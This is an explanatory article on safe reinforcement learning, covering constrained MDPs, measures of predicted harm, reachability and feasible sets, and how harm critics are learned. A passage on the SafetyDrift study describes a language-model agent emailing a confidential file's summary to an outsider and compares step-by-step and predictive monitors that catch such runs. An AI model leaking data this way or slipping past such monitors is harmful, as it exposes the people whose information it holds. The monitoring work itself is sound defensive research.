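# Using long-term value estimates in action selection under safety constraints

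## Why an action can pass an immediate check and still lead to harm

Robots, driving systems and software agents act in sequences. A delivery robot makes one turn and then another; an office assistant built on a language model opens a file, writes a summary and sends an email. Every choice changes what the agent can do next, so an action that does no harm itself can put the agent in a position where harm is hard to avoid. Long-term value estimates are meant to address this problem by predicting how much reward and harm will follow each candidate action (each option the agent compares at a decision). The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns from the consequences of its own actions. Engineers now also use it in robotics and with language models.

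### States, actions and rewards

The standard framework is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Sutton and Barto (2018) describe in the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the agent observes a state s, which describes the situation, and takes an action a. One step later, it receives a reward r, a single number that encodes what the designer wants, and enters a new state s′. The probability of each next state is p(s′ | s, a). The agent's policy, π, is its rule for choosing actions in each state, which may involve chance.

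A state is "Markov" if it contains everything about the past that affects the future. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot that observes only its current camera image. The robot can be moving at different speeds when it sees identical images, so the same action can lead to different places. This matters for safety because no check can account for a speed that the state leaves out.

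Sutton and Barto illustrate the framework with a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, which is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the charge is low, go back to recharge. Searching finds the most cans but drains the battery. A search that starts at high charge always finishes safely, though it sometimes leaves the charge low. A search that starts at low charge may empty the battery, in which case someone has to rescue the robot and it receives a reward of −3.

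The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time, which can mean passing up reward now. To keep the total finite in tasks that never end, the usual definition multiplies each further step by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

When γ is 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps after the first is weighted at about 35%, and a steady reward of 1 per step has a discounted total of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and the textbook calls the agent "myopic".

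### The value of a state and of an action

The value of a state, V_r(s), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows its policy. The value of an action, Q_r(s, a), is the total it can expect if it first takes a in s, even if the policy would have chosen another action, and then follows the policy. The subscript r stands for reward, and Q_r is the reward value.

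Nobody has to add up an endless sum to find these numbers. The total splits into the first reward and everything after it, and everything after it is just the value of the next state, discounted once. That observation is the Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

Q_r(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) × V_r(s′)

The value of an action equals the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the states it may lead to, weighted by their probabilities. The value of a next state s′, V_r(s′), is the average of Q_r(s′, a′) over the actions a′ that the policy may take there. If the agent always acts as well as possible, V_r(s′) is instead the largest Q_r(s′, a′).

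Take the can-collecting robot at high charge, and let α be the chance that a search leaves the charge high. The equation becomes

Q_r(high, search) = r_search + γ × [α × V_r(high) + (1 − α) × V_r(low)]

The first term does not include the danger of a flat battery. That danger is part of V_r(low), and it affects the decision at high charge only through the second term, which a myopic agent ignores. An agent that knows all the probabilities can solve such equations directly. Otherwise it has to learn the values from experience, commonly by correcting each prediction using the one it makes a step later.

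### Adding a limit on harm

In the can-collecting example the designer expressed harm as negative reward. Bista points out the weakness of this: an agent that loses 100 for a collision may still choose the collision if it expects to earn more than that elsewhere, or if the designer set the scale wrongly. The constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, keeps the two apart. Besides a reward, each step yields a cost c(s, a), which records harm or a breach of a constraint, and a limit d caps the expected total. Cost then has an action value of its own, with costs where Q_r has rewards. *SGPC* (2026), which presents a recent method for safe reinforcement learning, defines the two side by side. The cost version is one form of predicted harm, Q_h, for which higher is worse. The agent's problem is now to

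choose π to maximise the expected Q_r, subject to the expected Q_h ≤ d.

The framework predates its use in AI safety. Altman's 1999 book on the subject covers a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, according to its publisher, Routledge.

The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a controller for an industrial process that must stay below a maximum temperature. Entering the hot region incurs a high cost, and the controller looks for the best policy whose expected cost stays under a threshold. The survey notes that this guarantee holds only on average over many runs, so any single run may still overheat. A designer can instead require that no step ever breach the limit, or that the chance of any breach during a run stay below some small number. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning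 Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) treats the first requirement as stronger than the CMDP's limit on expected cost and the second as a different kind of requirement.

### A robot with three options

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut, take the main road or wait where it is, with immediate rewards of 5, 3 and 0. Whichever it chooses, the next state has a reward value of 10, which is what a steady reward of 1 per step is worth when γ is 0.9. By the Bellman equation, the shortcut has a reward value of 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14, the main road 12 and waiting 9.

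The shortcut, the main road and waiting all carry no risk during the next three steps. Exactly four steps after the choice, the shortcut leads to a violation, such as a collision, with probability 0.30. The probability is 0.02 for the main road and 0 for waiting. The shortcut might be a lane too narrow to turn round in, with a blind crossing at the far end. The designer has set the limit on predicted harm, which here means the probability of that violation, at 0.05.

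| Candidate action | Immediate reward | Reward value of next state | Q_r | Chance of violation at the next step | Chance of violation exactly four steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 5 | 10 | 14 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Main road | 3 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

A one-step check compares the risk of the next step with the limit. That risk is 0 for all three actions, so all three pass. The robot then chooses the action with the highest reward, which is the shortcut. The shortcut earns 2 more units of reward than the main road, but its overall risk is fifteen times as high and six times the designer's limit.

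A more accurate reward value would not have prevented this, because Q_r adds up only rewards and the collision is a cost. Q_r already covers the distant future, where most of the shortcut's 14 units come from. Comparing the four-step risk with the limit would have ruled out the shortcut and left the main road as the best option.

The best policy also depends on whether the limit applies to each choice or only to the average over many trips, as in a CMDP. Under an average limit, the robot could take the shortcut on a share x of its trips and the main road on the rest. The average risk would be 0.30x + 0.02(1 − x), which stays within 0.05 as long as x is no more than about 0.107. The best policy therefore takes the shortcut on roughly one trip in nine and earns about 12.2 per trip, compared with 12 for the main road alone. An ordinary MDP of this small, finite kind always has an optimal policy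 that doesn't randomise, but with constraints the agent may have to. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* proves that with M constraints some optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a policy without randomisation. An average limit does little to protect a pedestrian at the blind crossing when the robot takes the shortcut, whereas a limit on every choice excludes the shortcut each time.

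### Harm that is certain before it appears

Moving bodies, including robots, take time to stop, so a collision often becomes unavoidable before it happens. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second and its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second each second. It needs 2.5 seconds and 25 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the driver cannot prevent the collision. Yet the driver's action would pass a check that covers only the next tenth of a second, because the car would still be about 18 metres from the pedestrian.

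Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, define a state as irrecoverable if it is not itself a violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. Robotics has a similar concept, the inevitable collision state, which *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) adapts to aircraft that cannot stop in the air. Every path the aircraft can fly from such a state eventually passes through a forbidden state. If at least one feasible path avoids collision, the state is safe.

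The driving benchmark *ReactBench-AD* (2026) illustrates how little time there can be to prevent a collision. It places an object in a car's path and records whether the driving model reacts. At a look-ahead time of half a second, braking at up to 8 metres per second squared could not have prevented the collision in 22% of the samples in one dataset and 28% in the other. There were no such cases at the longer look-ahead times. These percentages are not rates for real roads, because the calculation covers braking but not steering and the benchmark sets where the objects appear.

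An engineer can usually list the states that count as violations, such as the robot touching a person or the car being on the wrong side of the road. Listing the irrecoverable states is much harder because, as Thomas and colleagues observe, it would require knowing how the system moves from every state under every action, so the agent has to estimate them. For their method, they assume that a violation follows an irrecoverable state within some fixed number of steps. For the car, that number is the time it takes to stop, and a perfect planner that looked this far ahead could avoid irrecoverable states whenever that was still possible.

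Commitments can have the same effect as momentum. An agent with a budget of 100 places two orders for 60 each, with both invoices due next month. A balance check passes both orders because the account still holds 100 when each is placed, but the agent now owes 120. Bista describes a drone with a low battery that earns more by staying above a crowd of users than by leaving to recharge. If it stays, at some point it no longer has enough charge to reach the station, even though it is still flying and earning.

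An irreversible disclosure of information can look like routine office work. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, describe a language-model agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to an outsider. They tested several monitors on 72 recorded runs. A second language model that judged each step in isolation caught 52.6% of the runs with a violation and raised a false alarm on 38.2% of the safe ones. Showing it the last three actions raised detection to only 57.9%, with more false alarms. A monitor that estimated the chance of a violation within the next few steps caught 94.7%, with false alarms on 11.8%. The gap probably overstates this monitor's advantage, because it tracked the same things that the labels used to define a violation, such as the most sensitive data the agent had read and the most powerful tool it had used. The labels also ignored what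 the email contained.

Control experiments, where a violation is easier to define, support the same conclusion. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022) reports tests of a safety check at different look-ahead distances. In most tasks, looking one step ahead gave poor protection because the system easily reached states with no safe action. On a task with obstacles, violations fell as the look-ahead distance grew. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), safety mechanisms in robotics have long intervened when an unsafe region is within reach, even if the next action looks permissible. Many guardrails for language models still assess one step at a time.

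A check that looks only a few steps ahead can miss harm that occurs later. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a robot that looks two steps ahead. It avoids one vat of acid but cannot detect that a nearby conveyor belt leads unavoidably into another. Similarly, a three-step check would still allow the delivery robot to take the shortcut. A learned estimate of future harm can in principle cover the whole period after an action without simulating each step.

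A long-term estimate can be wrong, so it does not replace the immediate check. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven models predicted risks in recorded runs of language-model agents. Models that did well on near-term risks did not reliably do well on later steps. Models could also have high overall accuracy while missing many risky cases, because most steps are safe and predicting no risk is correct for those steps. The delivery robot therefore needs both an estimate that keeps it out of the lane and a bumper sensor that stops its motors on contact, regardless of the prediction.

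## What predicted harm can mean

So far, predicted harm has meant the expected total cost in the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) and the probability of a collision in the delivery robot example. Researchers also use a third measure, the harm at the worst point on the agent's future path. These measures can rank the same actions differently, so a limit such as 0.05 is unclear until the designer specifies which measure it applies to.

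### Three definitions

The expected total cost follows the Bellman equation, with costs in place of rewards:

Q_total(s, a) = c(s, a) + E[Q_total(s′, a′)]

Here E[…] is the average over the next state s′ and the policy's next action a′. Without a discount factor, the total is finite only if the task ends or the costs eventually stop. Costs can be any size, so a designer might assign 1 to a scratch and 100 to an injury.

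The probability of ever reaching a violation needs a simpler cost. Let c(s) be 1 if state s is a violation and 0 if it is not. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained robots with an estimate of this kind. Without discounting, their equation is

Q_prob(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) × E[Q_prob(s′, a′)]

If s is a violation, the factor 1 − c(s) is 0, so later states don't count and the result is 1. Otherwise, the result is the probability of a violation from the next state onward, averaged over the possible next states. The factor reflects the assumption that an episode (one run of the task) ends at the first violation. Suppose a robot is touching a wall, which counts as a violation, and has a 40% chance of touching it again at the next step but none after that. Without the factor, its expected total cost is 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, which cannot be a probability. With the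 factor, the total is 1 + 0 × 0.4 = 1.

The same equation includes the risk of a later collision in the value of the current action. If the delivery robot takes the shortcut, it has a 0.30 probability of colliding four steps later. No state before the collision is a violation, so at each of those steps the equation gives the average value for the next step. The shortcut therefore has a Q_prob of 0.30 when the robot is choosing its route.

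The worst-point measure starts from a graded scale, h(s). A positive h is a violation, zero is the boundary and a negative h measures the room to spare. The largest value on a path is either the present one or the largest of those still to come, which gives

Q_worst(s, a) = max{h(s), Q_worst(s′, a′)}

This is the reachability value. It comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method in control theory for finding the states from which a system can reach a given region or stay out of it. The equation contains no average because it assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result and that the policy does not randomise.

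*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a car that approaches a stationary obstacle and can brake at 10 metres per second squared. The paper sets h to minus the distance to the obstacle. If the car is d metres away at speed v and brakes fully, the highest value h reaches is v²/20 − d. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 20 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 25 metres away, the value is −5, because the car stops 5 metres short. If the obstacle is 15 metres away, the value is already +5 when the driver starts braking.

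Suppose every step with h above 0 has a cost of 1. In a predictable system, the total cost is then 0 exactly when the probability of a violation is 0, and exactly when the highest value of h is at most 0. The three measures are therefore equivalent as tests of perfect safety, but they can differ once some harm occurs or might occur.

### Where the measures disagree

Suppose the delivery robot must stay at least half a metre from pedestrians. Let h be 0.5 minus the distance in metres to the nearest pedestrian, and let every step the robot spends closer than half a metre count as 1 unit of harm.

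| Trip | Expected total cost | Probability of any violation | Worst point (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded pavement: 20 steps at 0.45 m from people | 20 | 1 | +0.05 |
| Collision: one step in contact with a person | 1 | 1 | +0.50 |
| Close pass: never nearer than 0.51 m | 0 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Wide pass: never nearer than 2 m | 0 | 0 | −1.50 |
| Gamble: 1% chance of the collision, otherwise the wide pass | 0.01 | 0.01 | +0.50 or −1.50 |

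The crowded pavement has twenty times the total cost of hitting someone, and the two trips are equally bad by probability. The collision ranks as more serious only when the trips are compared by their worst point. Measuring the depth of intrusion instead of its duration still gives the crowded pavement the higher total, since its twenty steps at 5 centimetres add up to 1 metre and the collision adds up to half a metre. The designer could set the cost of contact at 100, but would then have to decide how many small intrusions are as bad as one collision.

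An expected cost can also be low when there is a small chance of disaster. If contact has a cost of 100, the gamble's 1% chance of contact gives it an expected cost of 0.01 × 100 = 1. A trip on which the robot spends a single step 5 centimetres inside the margin also has a cost of 1. If the limit on average cost is 1, both are acceptable. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) object to expected costs for this reason in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A car has to keep a safe distance from other traffic at every moment, because it can crash in a single time step even if its average distance is safe.

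*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives an example in which two policies have the same average damage but differ in how much damage individual runs do. An agent can go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or go right, which ends the run. One policy goes left exactly five times and then right, so every run does 5 units of damage. Another policy meets a limit of 5 on expected damage by going left with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies average 5 units of reward and 5 of damage, but under the random policy about a third of runs do more than 5 units of damage, and about one in 38 does 20 or more.

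The close pass and the wide pass differ only in the last column of the table. A robot that records worst points can learn from a near miss which actions bring it too close, before it has hit anyone. Yang and colleagues therefore consider the worst-point measure better suited to continuous quantities such as distance. This advantage depends on a scale that continues below zero. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023) sets h to 0 in every safe state, so the two passes get the same value. Some harms, such as a confidential file leaving the company, have no natural scale.

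The worst point has the opposite weakness to the total, because it doesn't measure how often a violation is repeated. A robot that spends twenty steps 5 centimetres inside the margin has the same worst point, +0.05, as one that spends two thousand steps there.

### When the outcome is random

The gamble's worst point depends on whether the robot hits someone, which has a 1% chance. The average worst point is 0.01 × 0.50 + 0.99 × (−1.50) = −1.48, which hides the collision risk because it is almost the same as the −1.50 of the wide pass. The worst point across all possible outcomes is +0.50, the same as for a certain collision, even though the risk is only 1%.

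The equation for Q_worst also stops working when outcomes are random. Suppose the present harm is 4, and the worst of what follows will be 0 or 10 with equal probability. The worst point of the whole path is then 4 or 10, which averages 7. If the equation instead uses the average of what follows, which is 5, it takes the larger of 4 and 5 and gives 5. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) derives the general rule that, for a random quantity X and a constant k, E[max{X, k}] is at least as large as max{E[X], k}. Using the average inside the equation can therefore underestimate harm but never overestimate it, and underestimating is the more dangerous error in a safety estimate.

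The state needs to include the worst harm so far, because the best decision can depend on it. For example, a harm of 4 raises the maximum for an agent that has caused no harm yet, but not for one that has already reached 4. *To the Max* (2024) takes the same approach for agents that maximize their largest single reward, adding a variable that tracks the running maximum.

The probability of a violation avoids the problem. Ganai and colleagues define it as the expected worst point on a scale with only two levels, 0 for safe and 1 for violation, and prove that on this scale the average can go inside the maximum:

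Q_prob(s, a) = max{c(s), E[Q_prob(s′, a′)]}

If c(s) is 1, the result is 1, because a probability cannot exceed 1. If c(s) is 0, the result is the average over what comes next. Both results match the equation with the factor 1 − c(s). The probability thus keeps the idea of a worst point in a random world, but it discards how bad a violation is and how close the safe outcomes came to one.

### Which limit each measure fits

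A limit on average cost suits harms that accumulate and that a good run can offset, such as wear, energy use or minor delays. It also has the best software support. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that widely used libraries mostly implemented limits on total cost, either on average or on every run.

In a safety guarantee, "with high probability" can refer to the randomness of learning rather than the chance that a run is safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the phrase this way. It guarantees that, with high probability, every policy the agent tries while it learns keeps its average cost within the limit.

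Where one violation is enough to end the task or injure someone, a limit on the probability of any violation is a better fit. Wachi and colleagues note that such limits are hard to optimise directly, so many methods cap the expected number of violating steps instead. This also caps the probability of any violation, which is never larger than the expected number. The expected number is the sum of the probabilities of a violation at each step, so a run with several violations counts several times toward it but only once toward the probability of any violation.

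Limiting the expected number of violating steps instead of the probability of a violation can be very strict. If a robot that enters a forbidden zone typically stays there for ten steps, a cap of 0.05 on the expected number allows it to enter on only about 0.5% of runs, a tenth of what a designer who wanted to allow 5% intended. The expected number and the probability are equal if every run ends at its first violation. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a limit on a well-chosen cost can imply a probability limit, although the two are not equivalent. They extended a training method to accept either kind of limit and used it to train policies for a humanoid robot and a small drone.

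If no violation may ever occur, the natural condition is Q_worst ≤ 0. This condition can reduce reward considerably. The delivery robot, for example, could only wait, because even the main road carries a 2% risk. Wachi and colleagues observe that limits which must hold with certainty usually give more safety but less reward than limits on averages.

The worst-point measure can also enforce a budget. Yu and colleagues suggest letting h be the amount by which spending exceeds the budget. If each order counts as spending when the agent places it, the agent with a budget of 100 that places two orders for 60 each has an h of −100 at the start, −40 after the first order and +20 after the second. If its policy is to place both orders, the worst-point measure is already +20 before the agent places the first.

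### What will happen and what could be achieved

All three equations contain a′, the agent's next action, so predicted harm depends on how the agent behaves later. If the current policy supplies a′, the result is policy-conditioned harm, which describes what will happen if the agent takes action a and then carries on as usual. If a′ is instead the action with the least predicted harm, the result is best-achievable harm, which describes what could happen if the agent took a and then did its best to stay safe. For the worst point, the equation becomes

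Q*_worst(s, a) = max{h(s), min over a′ of Q*_worst(s′, a′)}

The same change works in the equations for total cost and probability, where the smallest value over a′ replaces the average over the policy's actions.

Suppose the car from the braking example is travelling at 20 metres per second with an obstacle 45 metres ahead. Full braking stops it in 20 metres. Its usual policy is to brake at half strength for passenger comfort, which stops it in 40 metres. The table gives the worst point in metres for three candidate actions. A negative number means the car stops short of the obstacle, and a positive number is the extra distance it would have needed.

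| Candidate action | Policy-conditioned harm: gentle braking afterwards | Best-achievable harm: full braking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Brake gently for one second | −5 | −16.25 |
| Hold speed for one second | +15 | −5 |
| Hold speed for two seconds | +35 | +15 |

Holding speed for one second leaves the car 25 metres in which to stop. Gentle braking needs 40 metres and full braking needs 20, so the action is unsafe if the car then brakes gently, as it usually does, but safe if it makes an emergency stop. Both predictions are correct because they assume different braking after the first second.

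The passengers can't count on the −5 if nothing in the car will trigger an emergency stop. Best-achievable harm is the policy-conditioned harm of a different policy, one that takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible. It describes the agent only if the agent will switch to that policy in time, so designers who rely on it need a working fallback policy. Similarly, an office assistant can safely open a confidential file if it will then refuse to email outsiders, but opening the file may lead to a leak if the assistant goes on to write and send its usual summaries.

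Policy-conditioned harm can also make an action look more dangerous than it is. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) trained a safety critic, a model that predicts harm, while an agent was still learning to act. Early in training the agent behaves almost at random, so even a cautious action can look dangerous in the data because reckless ones follow it. The researchers therefore trained the critic on runs in which the agent was already rejecting actions that the critic rated as too risky. For the same reason, Thananjeyan and colleagues trained their critic on the actions the robot carried out, including those of a recovery policy that took over in dangerous situations.

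A policy-conditioned estimate also goes out of date when the policy changes. If engineers retrain the car to brake even more gently, the old estimate of −5 for braking immediately no longer applies, although the road and the brakes are the same. Best-achievable harm does not depend on the usual policy, but it is harder to learn because the learner has to discover the safest behaviour as well as predict its results. A learner that has not yet discovered full braking would reject holding speed for one second.

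### The feasible set

A state is feasible if at least one policy, starting from it, avoids violations forever. In a predictable system, this means the best-achievable worst point is at most 0. The feasible set contains all such states. Every other state is either a violation or one of the irrecoverable states that Thomas and colleagues describe.

The braking car is in the feasible set if its distance to the obstacle is at least v²/20 metres, where v is its speed in metres per second. That distance is 5 metres at 10 metres per second, 20 metres at 20 and 45 metres at 30.

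Each policy also has its own feasible set, which contains the states from which that policy avoids violation. The car that always brakes at half strength needs twice the distance to stop, so at 20 metres per second its feasible set begins 40 metres from the obstacle. A state 25 metres away is feasible, but outside the set for half-strength braking. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a policy's feasible set as the area in which the policy is safe to use. A policy's feasible set always lies within the full feasible set, because any state from which that policy stays safe is a state from which some policy does.

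Yang and colleagues mapped these sets by training a policy for the braking task and running it from every starting state on a map of distances and speeds. After 10 rounds of training, the policy's feasible set was small, and the car crashed from fast starts that a better policy could have handled safely. After 10,000 rounds, the policy's set covered nearly all of the full feasible set. The car and the obstacle did not change, so the early crashes from feasible states were due to the policy.

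From any feasible state, at least one action leads to another feasible state, because a policy that can avoid violation forever from one state can also do so from the next state it reaches. An agent that starts in the feasible set and takes only actions with a Q*_worst no higher than 0 therefore never leaves it, as *Safe Score Matching* (2026) explains. So checking only the next step can be enough, if the check tests whether the next state is feasible rather than whether it is a violation. This argument requires exact values and a predictable system, but learned values are only approximate.

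The strict definition of feasibility is very demanding when outcomes are random. Even the safest driver has some chance of a collision on most roads, and a state with any such chance is not strictly feasible. Ganai and colleagues argue that this makes the definition impractical for a large share of states. They instead treat feasibility as a matter of degree and measure it by the probability that the agent never reaches a violation.

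### How reachability entered reinforcement learning

Control engineers could compute feasible sets with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability before reinforcement learning researchers adopted the idea. The classical method solves an equation on a grid of states, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a car described by distance and speed needs 10,000 points, and a system with six variables needs a trillion. Fisac and colleagues showed in 2019 that an agent could learn a discounted version of the reachability equation from experience. According to Yu and colleagues, this line of work produced only the safest policies and did not consider how well the agent did its task.

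Yu and colleagues combined the two aims in reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL). From a feasible starting state, the agent maximises reward while keeping the worst point no higher than 0. From any other starting state a violation is certain, so it only tries to make the worst point as low as possible.

The agent does not know the feasible set in advance, so RCRL learns a separate penalty weight for each state, and these weights come to distinguish feasible from infeasible states without labels. A state's weight increases as long as the worst constraint value the policy reaches from that state is above 0. In a feasible state, the policy can learn to satisfy the constraint, and the weight settles. If no policy can satisfy the constraint, the weight rises to its cap, where the penalty outweighs the reward.

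RCRL estimates policy-conditioned harm. An agent that followed the best-achievable equation would always take the safest action, and Yu and colleagues point out that this is necessary only at the edge of the feasible set. A robot arm deep inside the set, for example, can reach for an object quickly and still have time to slow down. Later work has kept the definitions but has not always estimated policy-conditioned harm. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) defines feasible states by the best-achievable worst point, and Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a critic to estimate that value for a humanoid robot.

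Ganai and colleagues identified several weaknesses in RCRL. It applies only to predictable systems, because of the problem with averages and maxima. It also gives the agent little to learn from, since making a path safer anywhere except at its worst point leaves the value unchanged. Finally, it does not ensure that an agent outside the feasible set returns to it. For example, a robot already half a metre inside a forbidden zone could leave at once or remain 0.4 metres inside for good. The worst point is +0.5 either way, so RCRL gives both paths the same value.

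Their own method, Reachability Estimation for Safe Policy Optimization (RESPO), uses total cost to guide the agent when violation is unavoidable. The robot that leaves then has a small total, and the one that stays has a far larger one. To decide when safety should take over from reward, RESPO uses the probability of a violation. Let p be that probability for the safest policy from a given state. The agent maximises

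(1 − p) × V_r(s) − p × V_total(s)

where V_r is the expected total reward and V_total the expected total cost. In a predictable system p is either 0 or 1, so the agent pursues reward in feasible states, where its total cost must be 0, and reduces harm everywhere else. In a random one, a state from which even the safest policy has a 2% chance of violation gets a weight of 0.98 on reward and 0.02 on reducing cost.

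Ganai and colleagues prove that, for predictable systems, the best policy under this objective returns to the feasible set whenever a return is possible, and does so at the lowest total cost, if the discount factor is close enough to 1. However, their training algorithm converges to a local optimum, a policy that small changes cannot improve, and the guarantee of a return does not necessarily apply to that policy.

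## Learning an estimate from its own later predictions

The delivery robot has to estimate the shortcut's 0.30 chance of a collision from experience. It could finish many trips and count the collisions, but most methods correct each prediction sooner, using the prediction for the next state. This approach, called bootstrapping, lets an agent learn from every step, but it also lets errors spread from one prediction to another.

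### One transition at a time

The basic unit of experience is a transition: the agent was in state s, took action a, incurred cost c and arrived in state s′. If the safety critic predicts the probability of a violation, the transition supplies this training target:

y = c + (1 − c) × γ × Q_h(s′, a′)

This is the earlier equation for Q_prob with a discount added, and with one observed next state in place of the average over all of them. The learner then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the target:

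Q_h(s, a) ← Q_h(s, a) + α × [y − Q_h(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets how far each update moves the estimate toward its target. Suppose the current estimate for the shortcut is 0.10 and the estimate one step into the lane is 0.30. No collision has happened yet, so with γ at 0.9 the target is 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27. A learning rate of 0.1 raises the estimate from 0.10 to 0.117, and repeated updates bring it the rest of the way to the target. Discounting has lowered the risk by 0.03, and this distortion grows with the distance to the harm. Reward values are learned in the same way, from the target r + γ × Q_r(s′, a′).

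A robot that sees through a camera has far too many states for a table, so a neural network with adjustable parameters θ computes the estimate instead. Training changes θ to reduce the squared error [Q_θ(s, a) − y]², treating the target y as a fixed number even though it is calculated from the same network's estimates. A change to θ that raises the estimate at the start of the lane may also raise the estimate further along it, because the two places look alike, and this would change y.

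The usual remedy is a target network, a second copy of the network that supplies the predictions for y and changes only slowly. After each update its parameters θ̄ become τθ + (1 − τ)θ̄, where τ is a small number. Abraham, Shi and Finn (2026), in *Long-Horizon Q-Learning*, set τ to 0.005. At that rate, if the main network stopped changing, the copy would take about 139 updates to close half the gap between them.

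### Waiting for the outcome

Monte Carlo learning takes its targets from actual outcomes, not predictions. After the robot finishes a trip, the target for the shortcut is 1 if it collided and 0 if it did not. These targets average 0.30, so they have no bias, which is error that would remain however many trips the robot made. Their variance is high because each one is far from the average. After 100 trips by the shortcut, the typical error of the estimate is about 0.046, nearly as large as the limit of 0.05.

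Bootstrapping reduces this scatter by sharing data. If four lanes lead to the same blind crossing, trips through all of them refine one estimate for the crossing, and the targets for each lane use that estimate. Bootstrapping also lets the robot learn before a trip ends. However, it introduces bias, because an error in the estimate for the crossing enters the targets for all four lanes.

A multi-step target uses n steps of the recorded run, followed by a prediction if no violation has occurred. In that case, the target is γⁿ × Q_h at the state the robot has reached. If a violation occurs after k steps, the target is γᵏ. Setting n to 1 gives ordinary bootstrapping, and extending n to the end of the trip gives Monte Carlo learning. As n grows, the target depends less on predictions and more on chance events during the run.

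Longer targets introduce another bias when the data are off-policy, meaning they came from a different policy than the one being evaluated. As Abraham and colleagues explain, an n-step target includes the results of the recorded actions that followed the first one. A five-step target can therefore make a cautious first move look dangerous if an older, reckless policy drove the robot afterward. It can also make a risky first move look safe if a careful human operator then braked where the current policy would not have. A one-step target avoids this problem because it uses only what the current policy would do in the next state.

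### Two failures on the robot's route

Bootstrapping is slow to propagate the harm of a distant violation back to earlier states. Suppose the critic's harm estimate is correctly 1 for a collision but still 0 for every other state. Only the last step is random, when the robot enters the crossing and someone may be there. In each pass, the learner updates every state once, using the estimates from the previous pass. The table assumes a learning rate of 1 and no discount, which is the fastest case.

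| Passes completed | Estimate for choosing the shortcut | One step later | Two steps later | Three steps later, at the crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The risk estimate moves back one step per pass. After three passes, the critic's estimate for the crossing is correct, but its harm estimate for the shortcut is still 0, so the robot would take the shortcut. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the shortcut first exceeds the limit of 0.05 on the 22nd pass. Updating a recorded trip in reverse order would be quicker, but training usually draws transitions at random.

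The other failure remains after the estimates have had time to spread. Suppose every target is 0.005 too low, perhaps because the learner picks the next action with the lowest of several noisy harm estimates. An estimate then contains its own error of 0.005 plus 0.9 times the error at the next state, which in turn includes an error from the state after that. Over a long chain of states, the errors add up to

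0.005 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.005 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.05

This error is as large as the robot's whole limit, so an action whose predicted harm should be 0.09 would be estimated at 0.04 and pass. Over four steps the error builds up to about 0.017, but with γ at 0.99 the same small bias could grow to 0.5 over a long chain. Errors that vary in direction largely cancel, so the danger comes from a consistent bias. Multi-step targets reduce the build-up because they use fewer predictions. If the same bias of 0.005 is added once every five steps, the total is 0.005 / (1 − 0.9⁵), or about 0.012.

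### Why repeated updates settle on one answer

Since each estimate depends on others, it is not obvious that the updates ever settle. The standard argument measures the distance between two sets of estimates for the same task as their largest disagreement about any state and action. An update rule is a contraction if applying it to both sets always multiplies this distance by at most a fixed factor below 1. *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) describes the Banach fixed-point theorem, by which a contraction leaves exactly one set of estimates unchanged and repeated updates approach that set from any starting point.

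The discounted equation for total cost is a contraction, which means that applying it to two different sets of estimates brings them closer together. Both sets use the same immediate cost, so the difference between their targets is γ times an average of their disagreements about the next state. If γ is 0.9 and the two sets differ by at most 1, they differ by less than 0.1 after 22 rounds.

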